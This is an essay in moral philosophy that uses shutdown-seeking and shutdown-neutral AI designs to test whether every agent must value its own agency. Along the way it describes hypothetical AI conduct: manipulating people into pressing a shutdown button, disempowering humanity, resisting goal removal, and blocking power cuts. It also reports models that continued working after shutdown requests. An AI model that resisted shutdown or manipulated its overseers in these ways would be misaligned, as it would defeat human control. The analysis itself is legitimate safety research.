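# Agents whose final goal is to be shut down, and whether every agent must value its own agency

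## The claim that every agent must value its own agency, and what would refute it

Constitutivism is a family of views in moral philosophy on which some norms or values bind every agent, whatever the agent wants, because accepting them is part of being an agent. Some constitutivists count the agent's own agency among those values, and so hold that anyone who acts must value being able to act. Alan Gewirth, Christine Korsgaard, David Velleman and Michael Smith have all argued that the nature of agency supports norms that bind every agent, though they disagree about what agency is and how much follows from it.

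Some AI safety researchers have described systems whose final goal is to be shut down, and others have described systems that are neutral about shutdown, in the hope that neither kind would resist people who want to turn it off. These systems are a test case for the claim that every agent must value its own continued agency, that is, still having and using its powers of choice and action at later times. If such a system could be an agent with nothing wrong with it, then at least one possible agent places no value on its continued agency, and the claim is false. Whether it could be depends partly on which claim is meant, since constitutivists have made several that sound alike.

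### Standards that come with an activity

Chess is the usual example. Katsafanas (2018) explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* that a chess player must aim at checkmate, or at least at a draw. Someone who moves the pieces according to the rules but has no such aim is not playing chess. The aim also gives the player reasons. If she asks why she should care about capturing a queen, the answer comes from the game itself. But if a driver asks why he should keep to the speed limit, the answer appeals to fines, other people's safety or respect for the law, and he can then ask why he should care about those.

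Katsafanas builds the general view from two principles. The first is a definition: an activity constitutively aims at a goal if and only if every instance of the activity aims at it, and aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. The second, which he calls Success, is that whatever an activity aims at is a standard of success for it and generates reasons for action. If action itself has a constitutive aim, as chess does, there are reasons that apply to everyone who acts.

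The appeal of constitutivism is easiest to see in one of Katsafanas's cases. Allen wants to murder his uncle, for revenge and for the inheritance, and has no motive that counts against it. If reasons depend on what a person wants, Allen seems to have no reason to refrain. If they don't, it is hard to see how a reason with no link to Allen's psychology could move him. A constitutivist hopes to find an aim that Allen has simply because he acts. A reason based on that aim would apply to every agent and still be connected to what moves Allen.

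That aim is hard to find, because walking to a shop, robbing one and taking a nap have no obvious aim in common. Velleman proposes self-understanding. He thinks people are drawn towards doing what they would understand themselves to be doing. Korsgaard looks for a principle instead of an aim. She holds that a movement is an action only if it is attributable to the agent as a unified whole, and that only Kant's categorical imperative (act only on principles that you could will as laws for everyone) fully unifies an agent. Smith asks which desires an ideal agent would have. Leffler (2019), in *The Constitution of Constitutivism*, gives a definition broad enough to cover all three: features constitutive of agency, "actual or ideal", explain why norms have force for us.

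What sets agency apart from chess is that nobody can decline to play. Korsgaard writes, in a passage quoted in *Agency as Normative Kind* (2025), that human beings are "condemned to choice and action": a person who resolves to stand still and do nothing has chosen to stand still. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, gives two reasons for thinking agency special in this way. Taking part in any game or institution is already a case of acting. And a person who steps back to ask whether she should be an agent is using, in asking, the very capacities she is asking about. (Critics reply that one can still ask why be an agent and not something very similar.)

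Ferrero argues that agency is inescapable in the sense that a person deciding whether to leave it is still deciding, and so is still subject to whatever standards govern decisions. He accepts that people do leave agency when they fall asleep, lose consciousness or commit suicide, and that some do so deliberately. His argument seems right, but it shows only that nobody can deliberate from outside agency, not that anybody must want to go on deliberating.

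An argument for the claim also risks being circular. Katsafanas illustrates this with driving. If driving means operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, every driver has a reason to stop at red lights, but only because the definition includes one. That reason doesn't follow if driving just means operating a vehicle. Similarly, a philosopher who defines an agent as something that works to preserve its own agency thereby rules out a shutdown-seeking agent without testing the claim. Such an agent is a useful test only if the definition of agency doesn't already assume the answer.

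### Agents, final goals and means

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) starts from a thin account of this kind, which he traces to David Hume. A bodily movement is an action when it results in the right way from a desire for something for its own sake and a belief about how the movement will bring that thing about. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) accordingly defines an agent as anyone with the capacities to know what the world is like and to realise desires in it. These definitions don't specify what the desires are for.

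A final goal is something an agent aims at for its own sake. Something has instrumental value for an agent if it is valuable only because it helps the agent reach another goal. A woman who wants to hear a concert for its own sake values her bus ticket instrumentally, and if the concert is cancelled she has no further use for the ticket. Most goals give an agent an instrumental reason to stay able to act, because an agent that can no longer act can usually do nothing more for its goal. Everyone in this debate can accept this. They disagree about whether every agent has such a reason, whether an agent can lose that reason, and whether agency also has value that doesn't depend on the agent's other goals.

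An agent could in principle have just one final goal. Regan (1999), in *Gewirth on Necessary Goods*, imagines a man called Zeke whose sole purpose is to glorify the god Baal by performing rituals, and finds nothing in the standard conception of agency to rule him out. Regan then borrows Bernard Williams's distinction between unconditional and conditional projects. An unconditional project makes a person want to stay alive to carry it out, as a parent might want to live to give their children a good start. A person wants to pursue a conditional project while alive but has no wish to live longer for its sake. Regan's example is eating at every three-star restaurant in France. Zeke's worship might also be conditional, since Baal might command only that he worship while he is alive. Zeke would then act for a purpose that gives him no reason to prolong his life.

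### Versions of the claim

"Every agent must value its own agency" is ambiguous in three places.

The word "must" in this claim can be read in three ways. It could mean that every agent does in fact value its agency. A constitutivist who made continued agency the constitutive aim of action would be saying this, since by Katsafanas's definition every instance of an activity has its constitutive aim. It could instead mean, as Gewirth claims, that every agent is rationally committed to valuing its agency, so that an agent who doesn't is inconsistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he argues that all agents want to succeed in their actions, that success in any action requires freedom and well-being, and that an agent who denies that these are necessary goods therefore contradicts herself. Or it could mean, as Smith holds, that every agent would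 value its agency if it were ideal. An agent that doesn't value its agency would refute the first claim but not, by itself, the other two, because an agent can fail to value what it is committed to valuing or what its ideal counterpart would want.

Versions of the claim also differ in whether the agent must value its present agency, its agency until it reaches its goal, or its agency with no end point. Strictly, only the last two concern continued agency. The first belongs here because a constitutivist can fall back on it if the other two fail.

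Finally, the mode of valuing can differ, since an agent might value its agency for its own sake or only as a means. This distinction is less obvious than it looks, as Regan's second character, Joan, shows. Joan wants to be dead. She will probably have to do something to bring that about, so she must value, as a means, whatever capacities she needs for doing it. She has those capacities only because she is alive. Regan argues that she still need not value being alive, even as a means, because if she were not alive, her goal would already have been achieved. So we can't infer that an agent must value something just because it needs that thing to act for its goal. The answer changes if Joan wants, for its own sake, to *kill herself*, since that goal includes an action of hers and she has to be alive to perform it. What an agent is committed to valuing can therefore depend on small differences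 in how its goal is described.

Three statuses, three objects and two modes make eighteen combinations. Six of them are enough for what follows.

| Version | Status | Object | Mode | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | does value it | agency without end | for its own sake | any agent that lacks the attitude |
| Commitment | is rationally committed to valuing it | agency without end | for its own sake | an agent that lacks the attitude and is not inconsistent |
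| Ideal | would value it if ideal | agency without end | for its own sake | an ideal agent that lacks the attitude |
| Standing-means | is rationally committed to valuing it | agency without end | as a means | an agent that can consistently let its agency go once its goal is reached |
| Until-done | is rationally committed to valuing it | agency until the goal is reached | as a means | an agent that can consistently not care about losing its agency before then |
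| Present | is rationally committed to valuing it | agency now | as a means | an agent that acts for a goal and can consistently set no value on its power to do so |

Gewirth comes closest to the standing-means version. He counts life and an undiminished capacity for action among the necessary goods because, he argues, an agent needs them for any purpose. Smith holds the ideal version, but he has stated it in two ways. In 2013 he required an ideal agent to want to do what she can now to make sure she has her capacities later. In 2025 he speaks of agents who have and exercise their capacities "at each moment they exist", and an agent could perhaps meet that condition while being content to stop existing.

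The last three rows are in order of strength. An agent who must value her agency permanently must also value it until Friday, so a case that refutes the until-done version also refutes the standing-means version, but not vice versa.

### What a counterexample has to be

Regan points out that if an argument about every agent works at all, it must work for any particular agent. Constitutivists also make a claim about all possible agents, not just the ones we have met, so a single possible agent that doesn't value its own agency would refute them, even if nobody ever builds it. It doesn't matter how strange the agent is. When Regan presented his paper at a conference, a common reaction was that it relied too heavily on zealots and monomaniacs. That complaint would be fair if he were disputing what most agents value, but it has no force because he is disputing what *every* agent must value.

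A person who wants to die usually wants many other things too, and a constitutivist can look for the required value among them. An artificial system with one stipulated goal is a clearer test case because it leaves the constitutivist fewer other desires to appeal to.

The critic does have to describe something possible. If Katsafanas is right about chess, nobody could be "a chess player who doesn't care how the game comes out", even though the phrase is easy to write. So the description of the system has to be coherent, and here two different ideas go by the same name.

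Decision theorists call an agent coherent when its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The agent can compare any two options; its preferences don't form cycles; mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse their order; and if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. An agent satisfies these axioms if and only if one can assign utilities to outcomes so that it always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. The axioms don't restrict what the preferences are for. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, say the theory treats reason as an instrument for achieving one's ends, "whatever those ends may be", and add that the interests involved always belong to a self but need not be interests *in* oneself.

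An agent that cares only about its own shutdown can be coherent in this sense. If shutdown has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, the expected utility of an option is the probability that it leads to shutdown. Any two probabilities can be compared, and their order has no cycles. Mixing two options with the same third one narrows the gap between them but leaves the higher one higher. And if three options lead to shutdown with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an even gamble between the first and the last is worth as much as the middle one. Hume wrote, in a passage that Smith quotes, that it is "not contrary to reason for me to chuse my total ruin", and the theory supports him as far as consistency goes.

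Constitutivists tend to require more of an agent than coherent preferences. For Korsgaard, the agent has to be unified, so that its actions come from the whole of it and not from some force within it. Smith grants that instrumental coherence takes an agent's final desires as given, but argues that an ideal agent's psychology must also be coherent in a further way. His example is an agent who wants, for its own sake, to believe some proposition. Her capacity to realise her desires leads her to believe it whether or not it is true, while her capacity for knowledge requires her to believe it only if it is true. Two of the capacities that make her an agent therefore conflict, even though her preferences may satisfy every axiom. Smith concludes that an ideal agent must have extra desires that prevent such conflicts.

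It may be reasonable to require this richer unity of an agent, but the requirement needs an argument, and the axioms don't provide one. Equally, a critic who shows that a system has a consistent utility function hasn't shown that it has the unity Korsgaard or Smith requires. Much of the disagreement over shutdown-seeking agents could come from the two sides using "coherent" to mean different things.

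### Four replies

A constitutivist who is shown a system that apparently places no value on its continued agency can answer in four ways.

1. Exclusion: the system is not an agent.
2. Hidden value: it is an agent, and it values its agency after all.
3. Defect: it is an agent, but a defective one.
4. Narrowing: it is an agent in good order, and the claim was narrower than the critic supposed.

Every version of the claim in the table can be protected by denying that an apparent counterexample is an agent. But if whatever fails the standard for agents thereby stops being an agent, no agent ever fails it, and the standard can't be used to criticise any agent. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, traces this difficulty to Aristotle, for whom an eye that cannot see is an eye in name only. Silverstein also quotes the remark "this is xenophobia, not criticism", which Peter Railton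 made about dismissing the offender as not one of us.

The hidden-value reply can again be modelled on chess. People sometimes play chess to lose, and Katsafanas answers that such a player is playing a variant or a more complex version of the game, in which her additional aims modify or overrule the aim of checkmate. A constitutivist could likewise say that a shutdown-seeking agent values its agency, but that its wish to end that agency overrules the value. But there should be some evidence of the overruled aim that is independent of the theory that requires it. The chess player may well provide such evidence by playing to win on other days, while a system built around a single goal may provide none.

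The defect reply requires a distinction between what makes something an agent and what makes it a good one. Silverstein suggests how the two could differ with the example of a house, which may be *for* providing shelter, because its builder meant it to be, and still let in the rain. Smith uses the reply when he calls an agent "less than ideal" if she is indifferent to losing her capacity to realise her desires later, or positively wants to lose it. The reply doesn't help the attitude version, because a defective agent that doesn't value its agency is still an agent. It can help the commitment and ideal versions, provided the constitutivist has an independent account of the defect.

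Narrowing is the most modest of the four. Ferrero says that a person who has decided on suicide remains committed to sustaining her agency for as long as her plan requires. This is the until-done version, and a shutdown-seeking agent could accept it without giving up its goal. A constitutivist who claims only this keeps a claim that may well be true of every agent, but gives up the idea that an agent must want its agency to last.

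Nobody can use both the exclusion reply and the defect reply on the same system, since something that is not an agent can't be bad at being one. Korsgaard tries to soften the choice by making action a matter of degree, so that the less well an action unifies its agent, the less of an action it is. Silverstein objects that this weakens the criticism of worse actions, because the worse an action is, the less it falls under the standard by which it is bad.

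## Agents whose final goal is to be shut down

Most goals give an agent a reason to keep running, and AI safety researchers worry that a capable system would therefore resist being turned off. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose to remove that reason by building systems whose only final goal is to be shut down.

An AI whose final goal is to be shut down would be useless if it could shut itself down immediately. Goldstein and Robinson therefore propose barriers to shutdown, which the operators remove once the AI has done some work. In one of their examples, the shutdown button is in a safe, and the operators offer the AI access to it in exchange for completing tasks. In another, they give the AI the goal of shutting down but order it not to, so it can reach its goal only by learning to disobey.

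This agent values its work only as a means to being shut down, and would drop the task as soon as it found a better way. Nate Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that the better way might be to manipulate people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent would have this incentive, but think designers can weaken it, for instance by responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the system almost off. Either way, the agent would value manipulation, like the task, only as a means to shutdown.

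### What is left to do after success

Suppose an AI's goal is to have at least a thousand paperclips exist. It makes a thousand, but it may have miscounted, so it makes more. After a million it is 99.999 per cent sure of having succeeded, but it still has a reason to continue, because making more would slightly raise that probability. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. They expect it from any agent that maximises expected utility, gives some probability to everything that could happen, and gets all its utility from at least reaching its goal.

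A shutdown-seeking agent can't entrench itself after it has succeeded, because no agent remains to check whether the goal was met. Goldstein and Robinson add an argument taken from Descartes. A thinking agent can be certain that it exists. If being shut down implies no longer existing, the agent can also be certain that it hasn't been shut down, so it can never falsely believe that it has. By contrast, an agent can falsely believe that it has made a thousand paperclips.

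That is right on their definition, but it covers only beliefs about past success. The agent can still be wrong about whether its next attempt will work, or whether someone will restart it afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that designers could define shutdown as computing use below some threshold. A system just under the threshold might still be thinking, and could then wrongly believe it was above the threshold.

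An agent can also take precautions before it attempts shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson consider an agent that expects only one attempt and is tempted to disempower humanity first so that nobody can interfere. They reply that attempting shutdown directly would be more reliable, since people might block an agent that was trying to seize power. This reply depends on which approach is more likely to work, because the goal itself doesn't stop the agent from gathering power and running for longer when that makes shutdown more likely.

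They also admit that the agent may resist attempts to remove its goal, because without the goal it would be less likely to shut down. It would then be protecting its goal but not itself. A constitutivist might argue that this still shows concern for its own agency, because an agent's goals are part of what makes it the agent it is. But the agent keeps the goal only as a means to being shut down, and it would willingly lose the goal and everything else by being destroyed.

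### Shutdown first and work second

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) describes two versions of the idea. In one, shutdown is the AI's only goal, and the operators promise to turn it off if it does a reasonable job at something else. In the other, the AI's primary goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to pursue a useful task if it fails at the first. Eric Zhang's forum post *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* (2023) describes a similar ranking, modeled on a cartoon character, in which the AI's ultimate goal is to cease and the programmers' task comes second.

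An agent that works because it has been promised shutdown treats the task only as a means, and it will lose interest in the task if it stops believing the promise. An agent with ranked goals wants the task done for its own sake, though less than it wants to be off. While it can't reach shutdown, it has the same reason to keep running as any other agent with a job to finish. It therefore values its continued agency at least as a means, as a constitutivist would expect. This makes an agent whose only final goal is shutdown a better test of the constitutivist claim that every agent must value its own agency.

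It also matters how strict the ranking is. If shutdown takes absolute priority, the agent prefers any extra chance of it, however small, to any amount of finished work. It ranks being off first, being on with the task done second, and being on with the task undone third. It therefore prefers a gamble between the first and third outcomes to the second outcome if the gamble includes any chance of being off. If the gamble includes no such chance, the agent prefers the second outcome. No gamble between the first and third is exactly as good as the second, so the agent violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. It would also never work on the task while it could pursue even a remote chance of shutdown instead.

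Conitzer worries about this kind of wasted effort, and suggests arranging things so that after a short while the AI does best to give up on shutdown and turn to the task. Finite utilities would help, and would also satisfy the continuity axiom again. If being off has a utility of 1 and finishing the task has a utility of 0.01, an agent that has to choose between them will try for shutdown only when its chance of success is above 1 per cent. So for the agent to be coherent in the decision theorist's sense, its "primary goal" must have a much heavier weight rather than absolute priority.

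### Death at zero

An agent can end up seeking shutdown even if nobody made shutdown its goal. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied idealised reinforcement learners, which receive a numerical reward at each step and act to maximise their expected total, usually with later rewards discounted. Adding the same amount to every reward ordinarily does not change what such an agent does, because every option gains equally, but Martin and colleagues found that it can change the behaviour of an agent that can die.

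Martin and colleagues represent death through the agent's probabilities. At each step the environment assigns a probability to every observation the agent might receive next, and these probabilities can add up to less than 1. The shortfall is the chance that no observation comes, in which case the agent takes no further action. To find the value of an action, the agent multiplies each possible reward by its probability and adds up the results, so the missing probability contributes nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a state it could never leave and in which its reward was always zero, even if nobody writes that zero into its goals.

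Suppose an agent can choose a job that gives a reward of 0.8 per step, a job that gives 0.3 per step, or an action that shuts it down immediately. Shutdown is worth 0, so the agent prefers the first job to the second, and either job to shutdown. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the jobs' rewards to −0.2 and −0.7 per step but leaves shutdown worth 0. The agent still prefers the first job to the second, but it now prefers shutdown to both.

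Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows how its environment works. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, and some action has nonzero value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain and immediate death. If its rewards are all negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The sign of the rewards no longer has this effect if the designer adds death to the model as an explicit state with its own reward, because any shift in the rewards then applies to death too.

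The results are less clear-cut for an agent that has to learn about its environment. AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of such an agent, becomes ever more confident that it will survive on its current path, however dangerous that path is, because the only evidence to the contrary would be its own death. Martin and colleagues also warn that no computer could run the agents they study, and that real systems may behave differently. But the dependence on the sign of the rewards also appears in working software. According to *DERAIL* (2020), which presents diagnostic tests for learning algorithms, many programs for imitation learning wrongly give terminal states a value of zero. The agents they train tend to end episodes early if the learned rewards are negative and prolong them if they are positive.

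Goldstein and Robinson mention the result of Martin and colleagues as a way to build the shutdown goal deeper into a learner, but the two agents want different things. Martin and colleagues' agent gets negative rewards and wants those rewards to stop, which only death can achieve. This fits their epigraph from Hume, who wrote that misfortune can make life "worse even than annihilation". If the rewards turned positive, the agent would want to live, whereas Goldstein and Robinson's agent would want to be off however well things were going. A constitutivist could plausibly say that the agent with negative rewards objects to the terms on which it has to act, and not to acting, but couldn't say the same of an agent whose final goal is shutdown.

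### An agent that works in order to be off

Suppose an agent values being permanently off at 1 and everything else at 0, and doesn't mind how long it waits. The shutdown button is in a safe. The agent can try to break into the safe now, with a 0.9 chance of success, but if it fails it will never get another chance. Or it can finish a task first, after which the operators will very probably open the safe, so that its overall chance of ending up off is 0.99. Trying now has an expected value of 0.9 and doing the task first has an expected value of 0.99, so the agent does the task first.

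If an accident were about to destroy the agent before it could finish its work, the agent would prefer the accident, which is worth 1, both to working and to trying to shut down now. So the fact that it passed up a good chance of being off today doesn't show that it values staying on, though someone watching might conclude that it does.

Danger during the work can raise or lower the value of working, depending on what the danger would do to the agent. A 50 per cent chance of a fatal accident raises the value from 0.99 to 0.995. A 10 per cent chance of damage that would leave the agent running but permanently unable to reach the button lowers it to 0.891, and the agent would then do better to try for the button now. So the agent has a reason to protect its abilities from damage that would leave it running and unable to shut down, but no reason to protect them from its own destruction.

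The agent does its task first only because a failed shutdown attempt is final. If it could fail now and still do the task afterwards, trying now would be worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999, and it would try first. This fits a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, set out in Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Under some conditions on its preferences, an agent will try to press its shutdown button if it prefers what it expects after the button is pressed to what it expects otherwise. Thornley's set-up assumes that an attempt changes only the chance that the button gets pressed, but in this example a failed attempt also ruins the agent's later prospects, so it can want to be off and still wait.

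The agent's choice also depends on how patient it is. If being off lost 1 per cent of its value with each step of delay, a ten-step task would be worth about 0.895, and the agent would try now.

The agent still values each option only by its chance of ending with the agent off, so its preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, as the simpler shutdown-seeker's did. Its ranking (accident 1, working 0.99, trying now 0.9) contains no cycle. If two options with chances *a* and *b* are each mixed with the same third option, so that the agent gets the original option with probability *p*, the mixtures differ in value by *p*(*a* − *b*). Mixing therefore never reverses their order. A 0.9 chance of the accident and a 0.1 chance of having to try now is worth 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, the same as working.

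The preferences satisfy the axioms easily because the axioms require so little that even a table of three numbers would satisfy them. The calculation doesn't show that the system has beliefs, or that it represents itself as the thing that is to be off. On the Humean account that Smith starts from, the system acts only if it does the task *because* it wants to be off and believes that the task will lead to that. The example assumes this explanation rather than deriving it from the numbers. The numbers also don't settle how much the agent is committed to valuing its own abilities while it is still working.

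### What counts as being off

The example gives a utility of 1 to "being permanently off", but that phrase leaves several choices unspecified. Goals that a designer might describe in almost the same words give the agent quite different attitudes to its own survival.

| What the agent wants | Would a fatal accident satisfy it? | What it has reason to protect |
|---|---|---|
| To be permanently off, by any route | Yes | Its abilities, for as long as it needs them to get itself turned off |
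| To be off for a while and then run again | No | Its chance of being restarted |
| To be off as many times as possible | No, since that would count only once | Its chance of being restarted, again and again |
| Every copy of itself to be permanently off | Only if no copy survives | Its abilities, for as long as a copy is running |
| To press the button | No | Its abilities, until it has pressed the button |
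| To turn itself off by pressing the button | No | Its abilities, and a button that works, until it is off |

An agent that wants a temporary shutdown wants its agency to continue. Goldstein and Robinson expect that it might set up defences before shutting down, so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off, especially if it also had another goal to return to. An agent that wants to be shut down permanently has no use for such defences, but it may want to make sure that nobody restarts it. Conitzer points out that we don't want it to do this by blowing up the world.

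The permanence of shutdown is also easy to lose by accident. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, model shutdown as a state that an agent can never leave. They then add a nearly identical state that the agent can leave, and call using it "playing dead". They show that an arbitrarily small change of this kind to the environment can turn an agent that reliably shuts down into one that never does.

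How an agent that wants to be shut down treats its copies depends on what it counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson note that an agent which regards itself as identical with all its copies might try to destroy the whole world to get rid of them all. An agent with a stricter view of identity might think that it ceases to exist whenever it splits in two, or even whenever it changes. If an agent wants only its current instance to stop, and a copy keeps running elsewhere, a constitutivist could reply that its agency continues in the copy. To rule out this reply, the test case needs an agent that either has no copies or wants all of them shut down.

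Then there is the button. Goldstein and Robinson worry that an AI trained to press a shutdown button may come to care about the button itself. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button, so that it could press it and stay on. Conitzer raises the opposite danger, that an AI which cares only about being off may find some destructive way to get there, and suggests combining the two: the goal would be to press the button and thereby shut down. That may well be safer, but it changes the order of preference in the example. Working is still worth 0.99 and trying now 0.9, but the accident is now worth 0, because the agent would not have pressed anything. An agent with the combined goal has to protect itself from destruction until it can act. (The difference between wanting to be dead and wanting to kill oneself is the same, and it affects how Gewirth's argument applies.)

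The claim that every agent must value its continued agency is therefore hardest to defend for an agent that wants to be permanently off, with no copy left running, and doesn't care how this happens.

### Whether training would produce such an agent

Goldstein and Robinson suggest training an agent in an environment that contains a shutdown button and giving it a large reward every time it presses the button. But these rewards fit most of the goals in the table. Someone has to restart the system after each press for training to continue, so the training record fits a wish to be off often just as well as a wish to be off for good. Goldstein and Robinson recognise the danger that training could produce an agent that maximises the number of its shutdowns. Conitzer adds that earlier training can interfere. A model that has learned to complete every objective it receives might put off shutting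 down until it had finished its secondary task.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe how training could produce nearly the opposite of what the designer wanted. Their argument begins with how people express preferences. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An AI that learns from such choices can mistake the means for the end, confusing the reward of a state (how good it is in itself) with its value (which includes the rewards it leads to).

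Marklund and colleagues show how much harm this can do with a model of three states. The agent begins in a common state that gives no reward and takes a long time to leave. It then moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1 per step, and then to a goal state that gives a large reward *M* and sends it back to the beginning. To maximise the true reward, the agent should keep moving. But an agent that has learned to assign a reward of *M*/20 to the intermediate state may stay there. If *M* is 100 and the agent has a 1 per cent chance per step of leaving the common state, it expects about 1.03 per step from going round the circuit and 5 per step from staying in the intermediate state. It therefore stays and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, which is the worst possible result. A similar failure occurred in the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder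 to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

They then apply the argument to shutdown. If people want an agent to shut down, they will tend to approve of steps towards shutdown. An agent that learns to value those steps for their own sake can take them only while it is running, so it may stay on to keep taking them. Shutdown fits the model quite well because an agent can shut down for good only once but may be able to repeat the steps indefinitely.

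This part of the argument is informal. The theorem covers only the three-state model, and Marklund and colleagues report no experiment on shutdown. They also describe the resulting agent as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. That seems too strong, because on their own account the agent values the steps as ends and staying on only as a means to more of them. The agent would still be a poor counterexample to the claim that every agent must value its continued agency, because it does value that agency instrumentally.

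Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár gave a more general reason for doubt in 2023. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that would have led to the right behaviour in training. If one of these functions favours shutdown in some new situation, swapping its reward for being off with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent with this second function will avoid shutdown. Since there may be many such states, most of the candidate functions would lead such an agent to avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that trained systems don't generalise like this, and that a model which wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. The objection seems right, and it should apply to a trained wish for shutdown as much as to trained obedience. But several wishes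 for shutdown fit the same training, and the objection doesn't establish which would carry over.

Current agents are some way from wanting to be shut down. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into the recorded work of seven models. The models complied in well over 90 per cent of cases overall, but some carried on even after verifying the request, explaining that they had work to finish.

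The claim that every agent must value its continued agency is about all possible agents, so these difficulties with training don't rule out a counterexample. They do limit what can be inferred from a real system. A designer who rewarded a system only for shutting down could not conclude that it placed no value on staying on. The designer would have better evidence if the system guarded carefully against damage that would leave it running but took no precautions against accidents that would destroy it.

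## Agents that are neutral about being shut down

Some designers want an agent that does ordinary work and doesn't care whether anybody turns it off, rather than one that seeks its own shutdown. One way to get this is to adjust the agent's utilities so that it neither gains nor loses when someone presses its shutdown button. Another is to give it no preference between running for a longer or shorter time. These two agents are neutral about different things, so they test different versions of the claim that every agent must value its continued agency.

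### Making a press cost nothing

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign that it has turned against people. A capable AI would first take control of the detonator. But if the AI didn't care whether the explosives went off, seizing the detonator would be wasted effort, and the AI would probably leave it alone. Armstrong proposes picking one event and adjusting the AI's utilities so that its expected utility is the same whether or not the event happens. The designer can do this without understanding what else the AI wants.

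Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply the idea to a shutdown button. In their model the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and then acts again. The programmers give it a utility function *N* for normal operation and another, *S*, that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is *N*. If somebody does, its utility is *S* plus a correction *f*, which depends on the agent's first action *a*:

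*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

Suppose an agent values normal operation at 10 and shutdown at 1. If it assigns probability *p* to the shutdown button being pressed, its expected value is 10(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 10 − 9*p*. Cutting *p* from 0.5 to 0.1 raises this from 5.5 to 9.1, so the agent has a strong reason to keep people away from the button. Adding a correction of 10 − 1 = 9 to the value of shutdown after a press removes this reason. Shutdown after a press is then worth 10, and the expected value is 10(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 10 whatever *p* is. If shutdown had been worth 20, the agent would have wanted the button pressed, and a correction of −10 would have removed that incentive.

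The agent still shuts down when somebody presses the button. By then its first action has fixed the correction, which adds 9 to the value of everything it could do next. If *S* assigns 0 to carrying on, then carrying on totals 9 and stopping totals 10, so the agent stops.

A designer couldn't just write the number 9 into the agent. If the agent won a lottery and its normal operation became worth 100, a fixed correction of 9 would leave it with a lot to lose from a press. The formula would raise the correction to 99.

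### Two faults in the correction

Soares and colleagues found that their agent won't make any effort to keep its own shutdown working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and could include a feature that halts the machines safely after a press. Leaving the feature out saves a little effort, which raises the value of normal operation from 10 to 10.01, but it makes shutdown a disaster worth −1,000. The correction then rises from 9 to 1,010.01, because it fully offsets whatever damage the agent's choice would do after a press. The agent expects 10.01 with or without a press, so it leaves the feature out.

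The agent also has a reason to press its own button when it gets bad news. Suppose a coin is about to land, and in normal operation heads is worth 10 to the agent and tails is worth 0. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so normal operation *given no press* would be worth 10, and the correction would raise the value of the case where the button is pressed to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm because it expects 10 with it, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin.

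Both faults follow from a general result. Soares and colleagues prove that, until the agent sees whether the button has been pressed, it chooses exactly as an ordinary *N*-maximiser would if certain that nobody would press the button. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this behaviour "effective disbelief" and treat it as something a designer might want.

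Soares and colleagues think they could perhaps fix the problem with the coin by having the agent reason about what its actions would cause rather than what they would be evidence for. They are less hopeful about fixing the problem with the machinery, because the whole method works by compensating the agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article on an AI safety wiki, adds that an agent that recalculates the correction as it goes along may disapprove of the corrections its later self will use.

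### The button and the power supply

The indifferent agent is neutral about whether the button is pressed, but it still tries to avoid being stopped in other ways. Suppose that its normal operation is worth 10 if it runs to the end and 2 if the power fails halfway, and that the chance of a failure is 20 per cent. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4. Installing a backup generator would lose 1 in work but guarantee 9, so the agent installs it. It would do so even if it were 90 per cent sure that someone was about to press the button, because it plans as if nobody will. It would also try to stop its programmers from cutting the power cable, but not from pressing the button, even though both would shut it down.

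According to three of the versions distinguished earlier (attitude, commitment and ideal), agents value, or should value, their agency for its own sake. The indifferent agent need not value its agency in this way, but the same is true of an ordinary agent that makes paperclips. As Arbital notes, such an agent resists being switched off only for the sake of the paperclips. So if these versions are false, the paperclip maker is enough to show it.

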